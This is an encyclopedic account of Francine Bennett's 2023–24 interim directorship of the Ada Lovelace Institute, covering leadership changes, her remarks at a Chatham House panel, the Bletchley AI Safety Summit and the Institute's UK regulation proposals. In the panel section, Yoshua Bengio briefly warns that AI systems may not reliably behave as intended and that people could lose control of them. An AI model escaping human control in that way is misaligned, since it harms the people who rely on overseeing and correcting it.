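# Francine Bennett as Interim Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 to 2024

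## The Institute and the change of directors

Francine Bennett, a data scientist, was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute from May 2023 to June 2024. The Institute is a London research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society, and tries to inform policy with its findings. Bennett first covered the maternity leave of Carly Kind, the Institute's first director, and stayed on when Kind took a job with the Australian government. Gaia Marcus, a civil servant, then became the permanent director. While interim director, Bennett attended the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on advanced AI hosted by Britain.

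### A research institute inside a charity

The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, endowed in 1943, created the Institute. Its launch announcement in early 2018 committed £5 million over five years and listed eight partners, including the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the trade association for technology companies. The launch came in the same month as the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash, and during the row over Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data. Dame Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, argued that the public often gets to scrutinise such technologies only after something has gone wrong. The Institute was meant to start public discussion of them earlier.

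The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to ensure that data and AI work for people and society. According to its *About* page, this means that the benefits must be justly and equitably distributed, and the Institute undertakes to represent people in debates where power is uneven. It therefore aims to speak for the people affected by the technology as well as gather evidence.

The Nuffield Foundation has remained the Institute's major funder. In February 2023, the Institute told applicants for chair in its *Chair candidate information pack* (2023) that the Foundation had extended its commitment to 2026. The Institute's *Our funders* page also credits the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, one of the founding partners. Nuffield gets its income from its investments, and does not raise funds or take government money. An interim director arriving in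 2023 therefore had about three years of core funding, and did not have to spend the term finding money to keep the Institute open.

The Institute is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation. The Foundation's *Governance* page describes it as one of three "semi-autonomous bodies" with their own governing structures, alongside the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. The Institute's board members oversee strategy, advise the director and act as what the chair's information pack calls "critical friends". They have no fiduciary responsibilities, the legal duties that trustees owe to their charity. The board sits below the Foundation's trustees, and its chair reports to them once a year. Between reports, the chair and Nuffield's chief executive are supposed to monitor how the Institute and its director perform against their goals.

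The Foundation also picks the director, and chose Kind in 2019 and Marcus in 2024. Kind, a human rights lawyer and former legal director of Privacy International, a group that campaigns against surveillance, started work on 15 July 2019 (Nuffield Foundation, *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*). In its brief for candidates, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) asked the first director to recruit the executive team, set priorities and manage the portfolio of work, draw up the annual budget, develop future funding, and represent the Institute to the media, regulators and industry. The director was to agree strategy with the chair and the board. A director therefore has real power over what the staff work on and over the Institute's public face, but cannot redirect the Institute alone.

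### Bennett before 2023

Bennett's career had been in data science. Bennett was an early employee of Google, later co-founded Mastodon C, a consultancy that helps local and central government use their data, and was a founding trustee of DataKind UK, which gives charities free data science support. Bennett's last job before the Institute was vice-president of data at Healx, a biotech company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. When the Institute announced the interim appointment, Bennett also sat on an advisory board of the Gambling Commission and on the Advisory Council of the British Library.

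Bennett had joined the Institute's board before becoming interim director. The Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute* lists Bennett alongside an economist from the consumer group Which?, the innovation editor of the *Financial Times* and a chief superintendent from West Midlands Police. All four came through open recruitment. On joining, Bennett called for "smart and critical use of AI".

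The Institute later described Bennett as a "founder member" of the board since 2019, but according to the chair's information pack, the founding members took their seats in 2018 and Bennett was one of four further members who joined in late 2019. The Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* introduces the earlier group, which included the social entrepreneur Alix Dunn and Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute. Still, by May 2023 Bennett had spent more than three years advising the director whose job was now open.

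### Cover for a leave

The Ada Lovelace Institute announced the plan on 8 March 2023 in *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023). Bennett would do the job from May to December, and would work closely with Kind until then to help the handover go smoothly. Nuffield later stressed the open recruitment behind Marcus's appointment, but the Institute mentioned no competition for this one, which is hardly surprising for eight months of maternity cover.

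A short brief made Bennett responsible for "progressing the delivery of the Institute's research agenda" and for leading the Institute "through its next phase of growth and development". The Institute already had an agenda in its strategy for 2021 to 2024, and nobody asked Bennett to write a new strategy. The phrase about growth and development also appears twice in the chair's information pack from the month before, where it describes the work awaiting the new chair and a refreshed board. It was the Institute's stock phrasing, and is hard to read as a mandate written with Bennett in mind.

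Statements made at the time also suggest continuity. Bennett praised the reputation for "rigorous and impactful research" that Kind had established, and spoke of building on Kind's leadership. Tim Gardam, Nuffield's chief executive, said that Bennett understood the organisation and its strategy and brought "a steady pair of hands", though he also expected the Institute to keep growing and to respond to new challenges from data and AI. Both statements date from two months before Bennett started. Such announcements are good evidence of dates and of an employer's intentions, but they cannot show how the work went, and employers don't use them to express doubts about someone they have just hired.

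### Kind's departure

According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2023* (2024), Bennett was already speaking as interim director in July 2023, at the launch of Nuffield's 80th anniversary programme. Bennett also attended the AI Safety Summit as interim director at the start of November. These dates rule out the common account that Bennett stepped in to fill the gap when Kind left for Australia.

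Bennett had been running the Institute for roughly half a year when Australia's Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, announced Kind's new job on 27 November 2023. His announcement, *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*, named her Privacy Commissioner, a post that had not existed on its own since 2015. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2023), the regulator she was about to join, welcomed the appointment the same day. Kind was still on maternity leave from the Institute, according to Joseph Brookes in *Govt appoints standalone privacy, FOI watchdogs*.

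The Nuffield Foundation's undated *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* confirmed that Kind would leave in February 2024, that the search for a successor had begun, and that the Institute would "continue to be in the safe hands" of Bennett. The word "continue" indicates that Bennett was already in charge when the Foundation published this. Kind started in Australia on 26 February, a date repeated in the regulator's own *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner* (OAIC, 2024).

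For about the first nine months of Bennett's term, Kind still held the title of director and Bennett was covering the job. The permanent post was vacant only for the last three or four months, from the end of February to June. The original arrangement was to end in December 2023, so Bennett served about half a year longer than planned. Nuffield gave no new end date when it announced Kind's departure, which suggests that the extension was to last as long as recruitment took. It also did not mention Kind returning to work before the move.

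Until late November 2023, the public plan was for Kind to return around the turn of the year, and an interim director who expects the permanent director back has good reason to leave large decisions alone. After that, Bennett was running the Institute until a successor, whom Nuffield had yet to choose, could take over. This perhaps didn't invite much more boldness. Neither the plan for Kind's return nor the later vacancy proves that the Institute's work stayed on course.

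### The successor

On 2 April 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced that Nuffield had chosen Gaia Marcus as director, starting in June. Marcus had most recently been a deputy director in the Spatial Data Unit of the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, the ministry then responsible for local government. The job was to ensure that policymakers used data and analysis, and to help local areas build their own capacity to do so. Before that Marcus had worked on a data-sharing service at the Office for National Statistics and on civil service reform at the Cabinet Office, and had headed the National Data Strategy, the government's plan for getting economic and social value from data while keeping public trust.

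Marcus had also worked for charities. At Centrepoint, which works on youth homelessness, Marcus delivered the UK's first open data source on the subject and a national helpline. Marcus worked on data strategy at Parkinson's UK, and at the Royal Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce worked with local communities on health projects that used data they had collected. Marcus holds a master's degree in human rights. On paper, the appointment is a return towards Kind's field, although Marcus arrived from Whitehall, whereas Bennett came from industry and data consulting.

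Bennett welcomed the choice, saying that a mix of experience in government, civil society and charities left Marcus "perfectly placed" to make sense of the concerns that the Institute tries to represent. Gardam said that the mission was "in expert hands". Gardam's statement covered the Institute's six years and Marcus's arrival, but it did not mention the interim year or give the Foundation's assessment of Bennett. The omission has little significance, since the occasion was the appointment of the incoming director.

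Bennett went back to the board. The Institute wrote that Bennett would "re-join" it, which implies that the seat had lapsed or been suspended in the meantime. That would make sense, because the board oversees and advises the director. The British Library's *Francine Bennett*, a biography from after Bennett joined that library's own board in October 2025, still lists the Institute's board as a current role. Marcus therefore took over with Bennett among the new director's advisers, much as Bennett had once advised Kind.

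### A new chair and a new chief executive

The Institute was also changing its chair. Sir Alan Wilson, formerly head of the Alan Turing Institute, had been the first chair, with an executive role while the Institute was being set up. The University of Southampton (2020) announced the appointment of his successor, the computer scientist Professor Dame Wendy Hall. Her term was ending as Kind prepared to go on leave. Applications for the chair closed on 19 March 2023, eleven days after the Institute had named Bennett, so late applicants knew that they would first work with a temporary director.

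Nuffield gave the post to Dame Julie Maxton for three years from October 2023. Maxton had trained as a barrister, taught law at the University of Auckland and served as Registrar of Oxford University before becoming executive director of the Royal Society in 2011, the first woman to hold that job. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's notice of the appointment, Bennett, as interim director, praised Maxton's "academic rigour and practical leadership experience" and thanked Hall. The Royal Society was one of the Institute's founding partners, and Maxton had spoken for the Society in the 2018 launch announcement.

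The chair's main duties include supporting the director and helping to shape decisions on the research agenda. Hall supported Bennett as chair for about the first five months, and Maxton did so for the remaining eight. Maxton took over in the month before the AI Safety Summit. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change of chair affected the Institute's work, but it makes it harder to credit or blame one person for what the Institute did that year.

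The Foundation's leadership was steadier during Bennett's term. Sir Keith Burnett chaired the trustees and Gardam was chief executive throughout. Gardam had led Nuffield since 2016, after a career in broadcasting and as principal of an Oxford college. In 2024 the Foundation announced that he would retire that September. Civil Society's *Nuffield Foundation appoints former senior civil servant as next CEO* (2024) reported the choice of his successor, Gavin Kelly, on 30 July 2024. Kelly, an economist, ran the Resolution Trust and had been deputy chief of staff at 10 Downing Street. He was to begin in January 2025, about half a year after Marcus took charge of the Institute.

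## What Bennett said in public

The fullest record of Bennett speaking as interim director is the transcript of a panel on the AI Safety Summit, which the international affairs think tank Chatham House held in late October 2023, a week before the Summit. Bennett had set out some of the same ideas that July, and returned to them in a conference talk in May 2024. The record of her address at the Summit itself is much less complete.

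### The anniversary talk

The July talk was part of the launch of Nuffield's 80th anniversary programme. Bennett and Archard (2023), *The future of artificial intelligence and data-driven technology*, is a pamphlet containing the text of the talk and an essay by David Archard, chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Bennett expected AI to amplify existing patterns in society, for better and for worse. It could take over much unrewarding work, lower skills barriers, and let learners have a conversation where they previously had only reading material. It could also entrench social and economic gaps, poison the information environment, concentrate power and reproduce the biases in its training data.

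Bennett then raised the harder problem of what to do when a system that learns from past human decisions turns out to be biased. She asked whether we should suppress it or treat its bias as evidence about the people and institutions that made those decisions, and she left the question open. If the second answer is even partly right, fixing or banning the software leaves the original unfairness in place.

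The talk was short and contained little policy. Bennett wanted good regulation and workable industry practices, but did not say which laws or powers would provide them. She was more definite about the Institute's research methods, which she said had to include the least powerful, "who are often on the losing end of such technologies". In *Provocations*, an online introduction to the anniversary essays, the Nuffield Foundation concluded from both Bennett and Archard that strong regulation grounded in evidence was needed.

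### A summit about frontier AI

By then the government had announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and brought together about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts' objectives were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research on safety, and a showcase of AI's good uses.

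The summit's scope was deliberately narrow. A UK Government press release promised a "small, but focused group", and the first roundtable in the government's notes on the opening day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), dealt with the misuse of frontier AI. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) explains that officials were consulting more widely in advance so that other important issues would also be heard. The Institute also helped to run the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events that week. People worried about biased algorithms or insecure jobs could therefore discuss these issues, but mostly not with the world leaders at the summit.

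The Institute was invited to the summit whose agenda Bennett criticised at Chatham House. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes it under academia and civil society, alongside the Centre for AI Safety, which focuses on catastrophic risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias.

### "A bit too narrow"

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, opened the panel by arguing that frontier AI was a reason for worry. He said AI systems were getting better at programming and would soon be a serious help to cyberattackers. Others might use them to design chemical weapons, or to spread disinformation at a scale no human troll army could match. He also warned about losing control of AI, since nobody knew how to build a system that would reliably behave as intended, yet companies were racing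 each other. Bengio wanted governments to register the largest models and the computing power behind them, and to license developers, so that regulators could withdraw permission from an unsafe system.

The chair, Olivia O'Sullivan, then asked Bennett whether the Summit was focusing on the right things. Bennett said that Bengio had made a very good case for frontier risks, but that the focus was "a bit too narrow". Algorithms were already part of everyday life, and more capable models would add more of them. Bennett thought people could want protection from ordinary harm without believing in a catastrophe. A government that thought only about the most advanced models could forget these nearer risks and put off national regulation that it already knew how to carry out.

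The argument depends on attention being scarce, so that a minister who spends the autumn on runaway AI will spend less time on, say, automated benefits decisions. That is plausible, but Bennett gave no example of the Summit delaying anything. Bengio later made the best reply of the evening, although he did not address it to her. For two years he had led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body of some 30 countries, and in his experience safety had not been "on the radar screen of any organisation yet". The OECD and UNESCO were already busy with other questions about AI. If so, a narrow summit filled a gap. But this does not answer Bennett's complaint about regulation at home, because neither the OECD nor UNESCO can give a British regulator more staff.

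O'Sullivan asked whether everyday and catastrophic risks needed separate processes. Bennett thought not, because the two were "very intertwined" and a better understanding of the models would help people deal with both. This is a good argument about research but a weaker one about policy. Bengio's favourite measure was monitoring computing power, which he thought feasible because only about three companies could build the necessary chips and fewer than a handful could train the largest models. A government could delay a purchase of 20,000 processors while it investigated, but that would do nothing about a crude algorithm that a local council runs on an ordinary server. Bengio admitted that frontier risks were only some of the risks AI posed.

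### Whether the regulators could cope

Bennett's most practical demand was more capacity for Britain's existing regulators. She said they probably could not yet regulate the algorithms within their remits, but that the country knew how to fix this. She also wanted better information about where organisations were using AI, and some shared idea of what a good outcome would look like.

Katie O'Donovan, director of public policy at Google UK, was more satisfied with the regulators. She saw arguments on both sides about the Summit's scope, but thought that British regulators were already dealing with many of the broader risks. She mentioned Ofcom, the communications regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the main regulators pool their expertise. These regulators oversee Google, so O'Donovan had an interest in finding the existing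 arrangements adequate. Bennett also wanted to build on existing institutions and warned against looking only for new ones, but the two disagreed about whether the existing ones were ready. Neither gave figures on staff or budgets that might have settled the question.

In a later exchange about elections, O'Donovan observed that British electoral law makes campaigners say who published their material, whether it is a leaflet or a tweet. Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, objected that campaigners could now use AI to tailor messages to individuals and test them on vast numbers of people, and that nobody had time to check every claim. This is close to Bennett's general position that the rules exist but regulators need the means to keep up.

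On regulation, Innes worried instead that people might become so anxious about risk that they did not use AI at all. She said that data science had helped hospitals see where demand was rising during the pandemic, and hoped that AI could relieve doctors of paperwork. Bennett did not answer this directly, but in her closing remarks she said that she had a pacemaker and was glad of its technology, though she was unsure whether it counted as AI. She hoped that its makers had tested it very well.

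### Who should have a say

Speaking about international agreements just after O'Sullivan had brought up social media, Bennett said that governments had got an earlier round of technology "very wrong" by leaving out the public and most of the world. Bennett suggested that someone from Nigeria would probably see the harms and benefits of AI quite differently, and that an agreement between the technological powers alone would not be stable.

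Bengio also wanted more countries involved, but for a different reason. He said that if one country controlled the most powerful AI and then elected a populist government that abused it, everybody could lose. He called this a single point of failure. His concern was the distribution of power, while Bennett's was whose experience shapes the rules. A treaty among twenty rich democracies would partly address his concern but do little for the Nigerian Bennett mentioned.

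Innes gave some evidence for Bennett's side. In a world poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, only about two in five people expected AI to benefit them and their communities over the next 20 years, and people in the countries that develop it were much more optimistic. Innes also said that AI companies had used outsourced workers abroad to look through disturbing material so that chatbots would not reproduce it. The Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute had surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them trust AI. Laws and regulations came first, followed by being able to appeal an algorithm's decision to a human.

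O'Donovan agreed that many countries should help to set principles and assess risks, but thought that decisions about particular products needed people with the right expertise and resources. Bennett did not say how the public would have a say in such decisions, or what should happen when different publics disagree. This was a notable omission because the Institute had made representation part of its mission, although she had little time to speak on a panel of five.

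### Cars and the single big risk

Christopher Townsend, an audience member, said that we regulate banks so that they do not fail and aircraft so that they do not fall out of the sky, and asked what the big risk with AI is. Bengio said one short-term risk was terrorists and other bad actors using AI in ways that threaten national security. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, was more concerned about everyday harms. She had just heard about a 14-year-old whose school thought ChatGPT had written his essay, and who had no obvious way to prove otherwise.

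Bennett disputed the idea that AI has a single big risk. She said that even cars, a fairly simple technology with one main use, don't have one. People don't want cars to crash, but they also want low emissions and good seatbelts, and there are rules about where to drive and park. AI has many more uses, so she said it would need arrangements at least as complicated, not centred on any one rule or harm.

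Bennett used the same reasoning to answer Alexi Drew, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, who had asked whether anyone could measure the harm that AI does. She replied that no single number could capture all the harms of AI, just as none could for cars. People would have to decide which types of harm mattered and work out how to track each. She wanted agreed ways of evaluating systems before release and monitoring them afterwards, and thought starting this conversation would be a very good outcome for the Summit.

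The comparison with cars is an argument against the idea that one clever rule could make AI safe. It does not help a regulator with a limited budget decide what to do first, which is perhaps what Townsend wanted to know. Crashes and parking offences are both problems with cars, but no government treats them as equally urgent. Bengio put frontier risks first because they could be very large and nobody yet had the tools to deal with them. That priority is compatible with everything Bennett said about complexity.

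Bennett played down the disagreement. She thought that she and Bengio would "probably say a lot of the same things about the outcomes", despite starting from different risks. Both wanted governments to start at home without waiting for a treaty, and both wanted more capable regulators, better ways of measuring harm and a voice for countries outside the leading powers. But on this record, Bennett did not comment on Bengio's two most specific proposals, licensing and monitoring computing power, even when a student asked the panel about monitoring.

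### The address at Bletchley Park

According to the Nuffield Foundation's annual report, Bennett "addressed world leaders and luminaries from the tech sector and beyond" at the Summit, and stressed that people and society should be at the centre of all discussions about AI safety. This is a paraphrase by a proud employer. The Foundation does not say how long she spoke, in which session, or whether she told the leaders that their agenda was too narrow.

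World leaders, AI developers and civil society representatives met at the AI Safety Summit on 2 November, so Bennett probably spoke then. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of that day's roundtables name only the ministers who chaired them. The British Library biography mentions appearances on BBC television and on *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme, but doesn't give their dates or subjects.

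A week before the Summit, Bennett had asked for evaluation and monitoring to become normal for AI in general. A government account on the UK Parliament website lists a joint agreement at the Summit to test frontier models before and after release. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone, according to the UK Government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes, 2 November 2023* (2023), was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The agreement covered only frontier models, and there is no sign that Bennett's remarks brought it about.

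Many participants seem to have shared Bennett's view of the Summit's scope. In the chair's summary, the UK Government recorded calls to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and added that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had called for action on both. But the firm commitments, the testing agreement and a scientific report that Bengio was to lead, were both about frontier AI, while current harms received only discussion and references to work elsewhere.

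Bennett had mostly said "we" at Chatham House, and her criticism matched the Institute's position. *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the Institute as writing that many in industry, academia and civil society had rejected the focus as "overly narrow". The Institute also signed a joint civil society statement making a similar criticism.

### Crash tests and food poisoning

On 9 May 2024, about a month before Marcus took over, Bennett opened a financial technology conference in Milton Keynes. Her slides, Bennett (2024), *Unintended consequences of AI*, expand the comparison with cars into a set of proposals. They propose that society should crash-test AI, as it does cars, assign liability for harm, as with food poisoning, hear the people affected, as with planning permission, and let them contest decisions and ask for explanations, as with human bureaucracies. All four ideas come from rules that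 most people already know, which fits Bennett's earlier preference for making existing institutions work.

In her talk at JUXT's XT24 conference, Bennett used Horizon as a cautionary tale. Horizon was the accounting software behind the Post Office scandal, in which faulty records led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent branch managers. JUXT, which organised the conference, described the example in *AI* (2024) as a warning about the harm people suffer when technology fails. Barber (2024), a fellow speaker, reports in *Thoughts from JUXT's XT24 Conference* that Bennett blamed the assumption that the system was infallible, and considered such failures far more likely than superintelligent robots. This is blunter than anything she said in front of Bengio, though the wording is Barber's.

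Barber also noted two arguments about testing. The first is that developers often avoid the hard work of specifying what a system should do, and then have nothing to test it against. The second is that people are better at checking an unreliable system than a reliable one, because when errors are rare they begin to trust the output and stop looking. This complicates any plan to make AI safe by having a human approve its decisions, since people will check less carefully as the system improves.

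The crash test is the least convincing of the four proposals. A car maker can crash a few cars and learn a lot about the rest, because they are built alike and obey the same physics. Bennett herself warns in her slides that AI models give slightly different outputs each time, and that nobody can investigate why they do what they do. A tester would need to run a great many tests, and might still miss an unusual failure. Liability and the right to contest a decision seem stronger because they do not depend on foreseeing the failure.

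### A later, personal view

Bennett recorded *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility in AI with Francine Bennett* (2024), a podcast episode from the Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of the IT company Infosys, about six months after her term as interim director ended. By then she was on the Ada Lovelace Institute's board and spoke for herself, so the episode is poor evidence of its position during her term.

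Much of what Bennett said was familiar. She wanted governments to push harder for transparency about the data that goes into models and how the models work. She sympathised with officials who had to regulate amid unknowns while worrying about missing an economic opportunity, but she asked for "a little bit more proactive regulation" so that they would not wait for harms to appear, as they had with social media. She also complained that the leaders governments consulted were typically white Californian men in their thirties, making judgement calls from a narrow range of experience. This extended her Chatham House argument about Nigeria to the companies themselves.

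The host, Kate Bevan, asks every guest whether AI is going to kill us. Bennett said "No" and added that climate change would probably do so first. She was more concerned about energy use and the concentration of power, which she thought people discussed too little. Bengio had discussed the concentration of power at length on the Chatham House panel, where he called democracy its antithesis. Bennett gave no reasons for her "No". The answer is in slight tension with her earlier praise for Bengio's case, though a person can take bioweapons and cyberattacks seriously without expecting human extinction.

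Bevan also asked whether AI was at the top of its hype cycle. Bennett admitted that she might look foolish later, but predicted that it would "slow down a lot in the next year" because expectations had run too far ahead of what anyone could deliver in a short time. According to Barber, she had said earlier, at the Milton Keynes conference, that some companies were running out of training data and that their technology chiefs sounded less bullish.

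As a forecast about the technology, this was wrong, because AI did not slow down in 2025. But the question was about hype, and Bennett may have meant that businesses would be slow to see the benefits. She added that even the existing tools would take longer to play out, which fits that reading. Her expectation that generative AI would prove significant in the longer term was safer, as was her advice that companies sort out their data whatever happened.

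## What the Institute argued under Bennett

When Bennett told the Chatham House audience that British regulators probably could not yet cope with AI, she was drawing on an argument her staff had published three months earlier. They thought Britain's plans left too many people unprotected and that only new law would fix this. Over the next ten months they applied the argument to the Summit, the Government's policy and the new AI Safety Institute.

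### The white paper and its gaps

In March 2023, shortly before Bennett's term, the Government published its AI regulation white paper, a formal policy proposal. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply the principles in their own sectors, and new "central functions" inside government would monitor risks and help the regulators coordinate. The Government did not plan to create an AI law or an AI regulator, and existing regulators would at first have no legal duty to take the principles into account.

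Matt Davies wrote the main reply, the Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), with contributions from Octavia Reeve and from Michael Birtwistle, the associate director for law and policy. They welcomed the central functions, which the Institute had recommended in 2021. They doubted whether the principles would cover the whole economy, whether regulators had the powers and money to apply them, and whether the plans would take effect soon enough.

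Finance and medicines already had strong regulators, but nobody comprehensively regulated recruitment and employment. An uneven network of bodies oversaw schools and the police. Most shops had no direct regulator, and central government departments often had none when they administered benefits or looked for tax fraud. People in these areas would depend on general laws, mainly the UK GDPR, which governs personal data, and the Equality Act 2010.

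The Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to find out how much those laws would help. Davies and colleagues also drew on desk research, a national survey, three research papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned, and two roundtables. More than 30 organisations took part in the roundtables, including the Trades Union Congress, DeepMind and the Office for AI.

### A worker and a rota

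AWO worked through three imaginary cases: software that manages workplace shifts, a mortgage application that involves biometric data, and a chatbot that advises benefits claimants. In each case the lawyers asked what the law required in advance, whether a regulator would step in, whether the person could discover and prove the harm, and whether they could get redress in practice.

Suppose the shift software gives a shop worker fewer and more erratic hours. Data protection and equality law put some duties on her employer but don't stop the employer from using the tool. A regulator is unlikely to help, because the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cover the entire economy with limited powers, money and information. Her pay statements may give her some indication of what happened. To enforce her data rights, she has to bring a civil claim, which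 AWO considered impractical. An employment tribunal can hear some complaints about discrimination or dismissal, but if the software has only made her job worse, she probably has no case.

The mortgage applicant is better off, with a strong regulator and a free ombudsman. But AWO thought this person would find it especially hard to discover the harm, and the ombudsman is little help unless they know they have something to complain about.

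These hypotheticals are good evidence of what the law allows, but they cannot show how often such harm happens. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as it then stood. The Bill would have relaxed Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which barred organisations, with a few exceptions, from leaving significant decisions about people entirely to software.

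### What the Institute wanted

The Ada Lovelace Institute made 18 recommendations, several of which would have helped the shop worker. It asked the Government to reconsider the Bill, explain who would apply the principles where no regulator existed, and pilot an AI ombudsman to take up individual complaints. It also wanted regulators to have a legal duty to consider the principles and report their progress to Parliament, with funding comparable to that for aviation or medicines, which it put at tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

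Other recommendations dealt with foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that other companies build products on. If a fault in a product comes from the underlying model, a regulator that checks only the product may never reach the model's developer. The Institute therefore wanted clearer liability rules and compulsory reporting by developers, including on their training data and internal audits.

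It also suggested that the Government should monitor the use of computing power and that leading developers should give notice of large training runs. So the Institute had a view on monitoring, although Bennett did not give one when Bengio proposed it at Chatham House.

### A broad meaning of safety

With the Summit two months away, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, argued that the hosts should define AI safety broadly. They divided AI's harms into four classes:

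- **Accidental harms** occur when a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when a self-driving car crashes or a recruitment tool discriminates.
- **Misuse harms** come from people who use AI maliciously, for example to produce misinformation.
- **Supply chain harms** arise while companies are making AI, and include bad working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data.
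- **Structural harms** come from AI's effects on social, political and economic systems, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

Davies had used almost the same classes in July. These classes include harms that a laboratory test of a model would miss. Davies and Birtwistle argued that danger depends heavily on where people use a system, so an old model in a new setting can do unexpected damage. The victims also vary by harm, with deepfake pornography overwhelmingly hurting women and poor conditions in the supply chain mostly affecting low-paid workers in the Global South.

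The Institute also objected to "frontier AI" as a target for regulation, because nobody had an agreed way to identify a frontier model and the frontier keeps moving. That is a fair point about drafting a law. But the Institute also wrote that a focus on extreme risks would direct attention to problems that "remain speculative", and if the frontier moves, some of those problems may soon become less speculative.

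Davies and Birtwistle argued that there was no need to choose between addressing near-term and extreme risks, because testing before release and accountability for developers would help with both. Bennett said much the same at Chatham House. This somewhat weakens the complaint that the summit was too narrow, because governments that developed these measures for frontier models would have done part of the work needed for other systems.

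They accepted voluntary commitments from companies as a first step, provided that governments soon made them compulsory, with strong penalties.

### Evidence to the Lords

On 17 October 2023 Birtwistle made the case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The transcript, *Large language models* (2023), also includes evidence from witnesses sent by two of the Institute's founding partners, both of whom were happier with the white paper than he was.

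Katherine Holden of techUK said that sector regulators knew their own fields best and that many already had enough power. She wanted a thorough review of the risks before regulators were given more. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out that the risks of using a language model to write poetry differ from those of using it to recommend medical treatment, so existing regulators might be best placed to write any new rules.

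Birtwistle agreed that regulating AI close to where people use it had advantages. But he objected that this approach needs well-funded regulators with adequate powers in every field, which Britain didn't have. Perhaps five or six digital regulators were in a good position, but dozens of others were not. Few could investigate the developers. He gave the example of a medical device built on a foundation model. The medicines regulator could tell the developer to prevent discrimination in medical devices, but could not make it fix the same model for everybody else.

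The three witnesses' views overlapped. Holden and Ostmann both thought that regulators needed more money and skills, and Ostmann acknowledged gaps in regulators' ability to reach developers. Birtwistle also told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Institute had "not taken a position" on whether a new body should fill the gaps. He asked for functions and powers without specifying which body should hold them.

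### The communique

Despite its title, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) came out on 1 November, the first day of the Summit, before the signatories had seen the final outcome. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and regulate well-established harms. They also set three priorities for international work on AI safety: researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, research should be independent of industry, and governments should require basic transparency and testing without waiting for more research.

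Seven organisations signed the appeal: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. Five individuals also signed: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks, so the appeal had support beyond people who thought such risks a distraction. The signatories admitted that they were a small group and could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

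The Institute signed as an organisation, so Bennett's name does not appear. As interim director she very probably approved the text, but nothing shows whether she helped to write it.

### Whether to wait for a law

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government's response to the consultation on its white paper, published on 6 February 2024, explained why ministers were not yet legislating. They accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules. But they argued that AI was changing fast, and that a law passed before anyone properly understood the risks might contain the wrong measures and be hard to adapt. Voluntary measures, they said, would let the Government learn what worked. Seven leading companies had already published their safety policies at its request. The Government said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

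In the meantime, the Government offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills and tools, and asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also outlined future obligations for the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with thresholds based on computing power and tests of the models' abilities.

Birtwistle replied the next day in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024). He gave ministers credit for moving beyond their initial light touch, but called the policy "all eyes, no hands" because the Government could see risks coming and had not given itself the power to stop them. He said the policy had no answer for workplaces or for tax and benefits, and depended on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. He also said that a new law would probably take at least a year, and that in about that time ChatGPT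 and similar systems had gone from a niche research subject to the fastest-adopted digital product in history. He did not want to wait for "a Post Office-style scandal".

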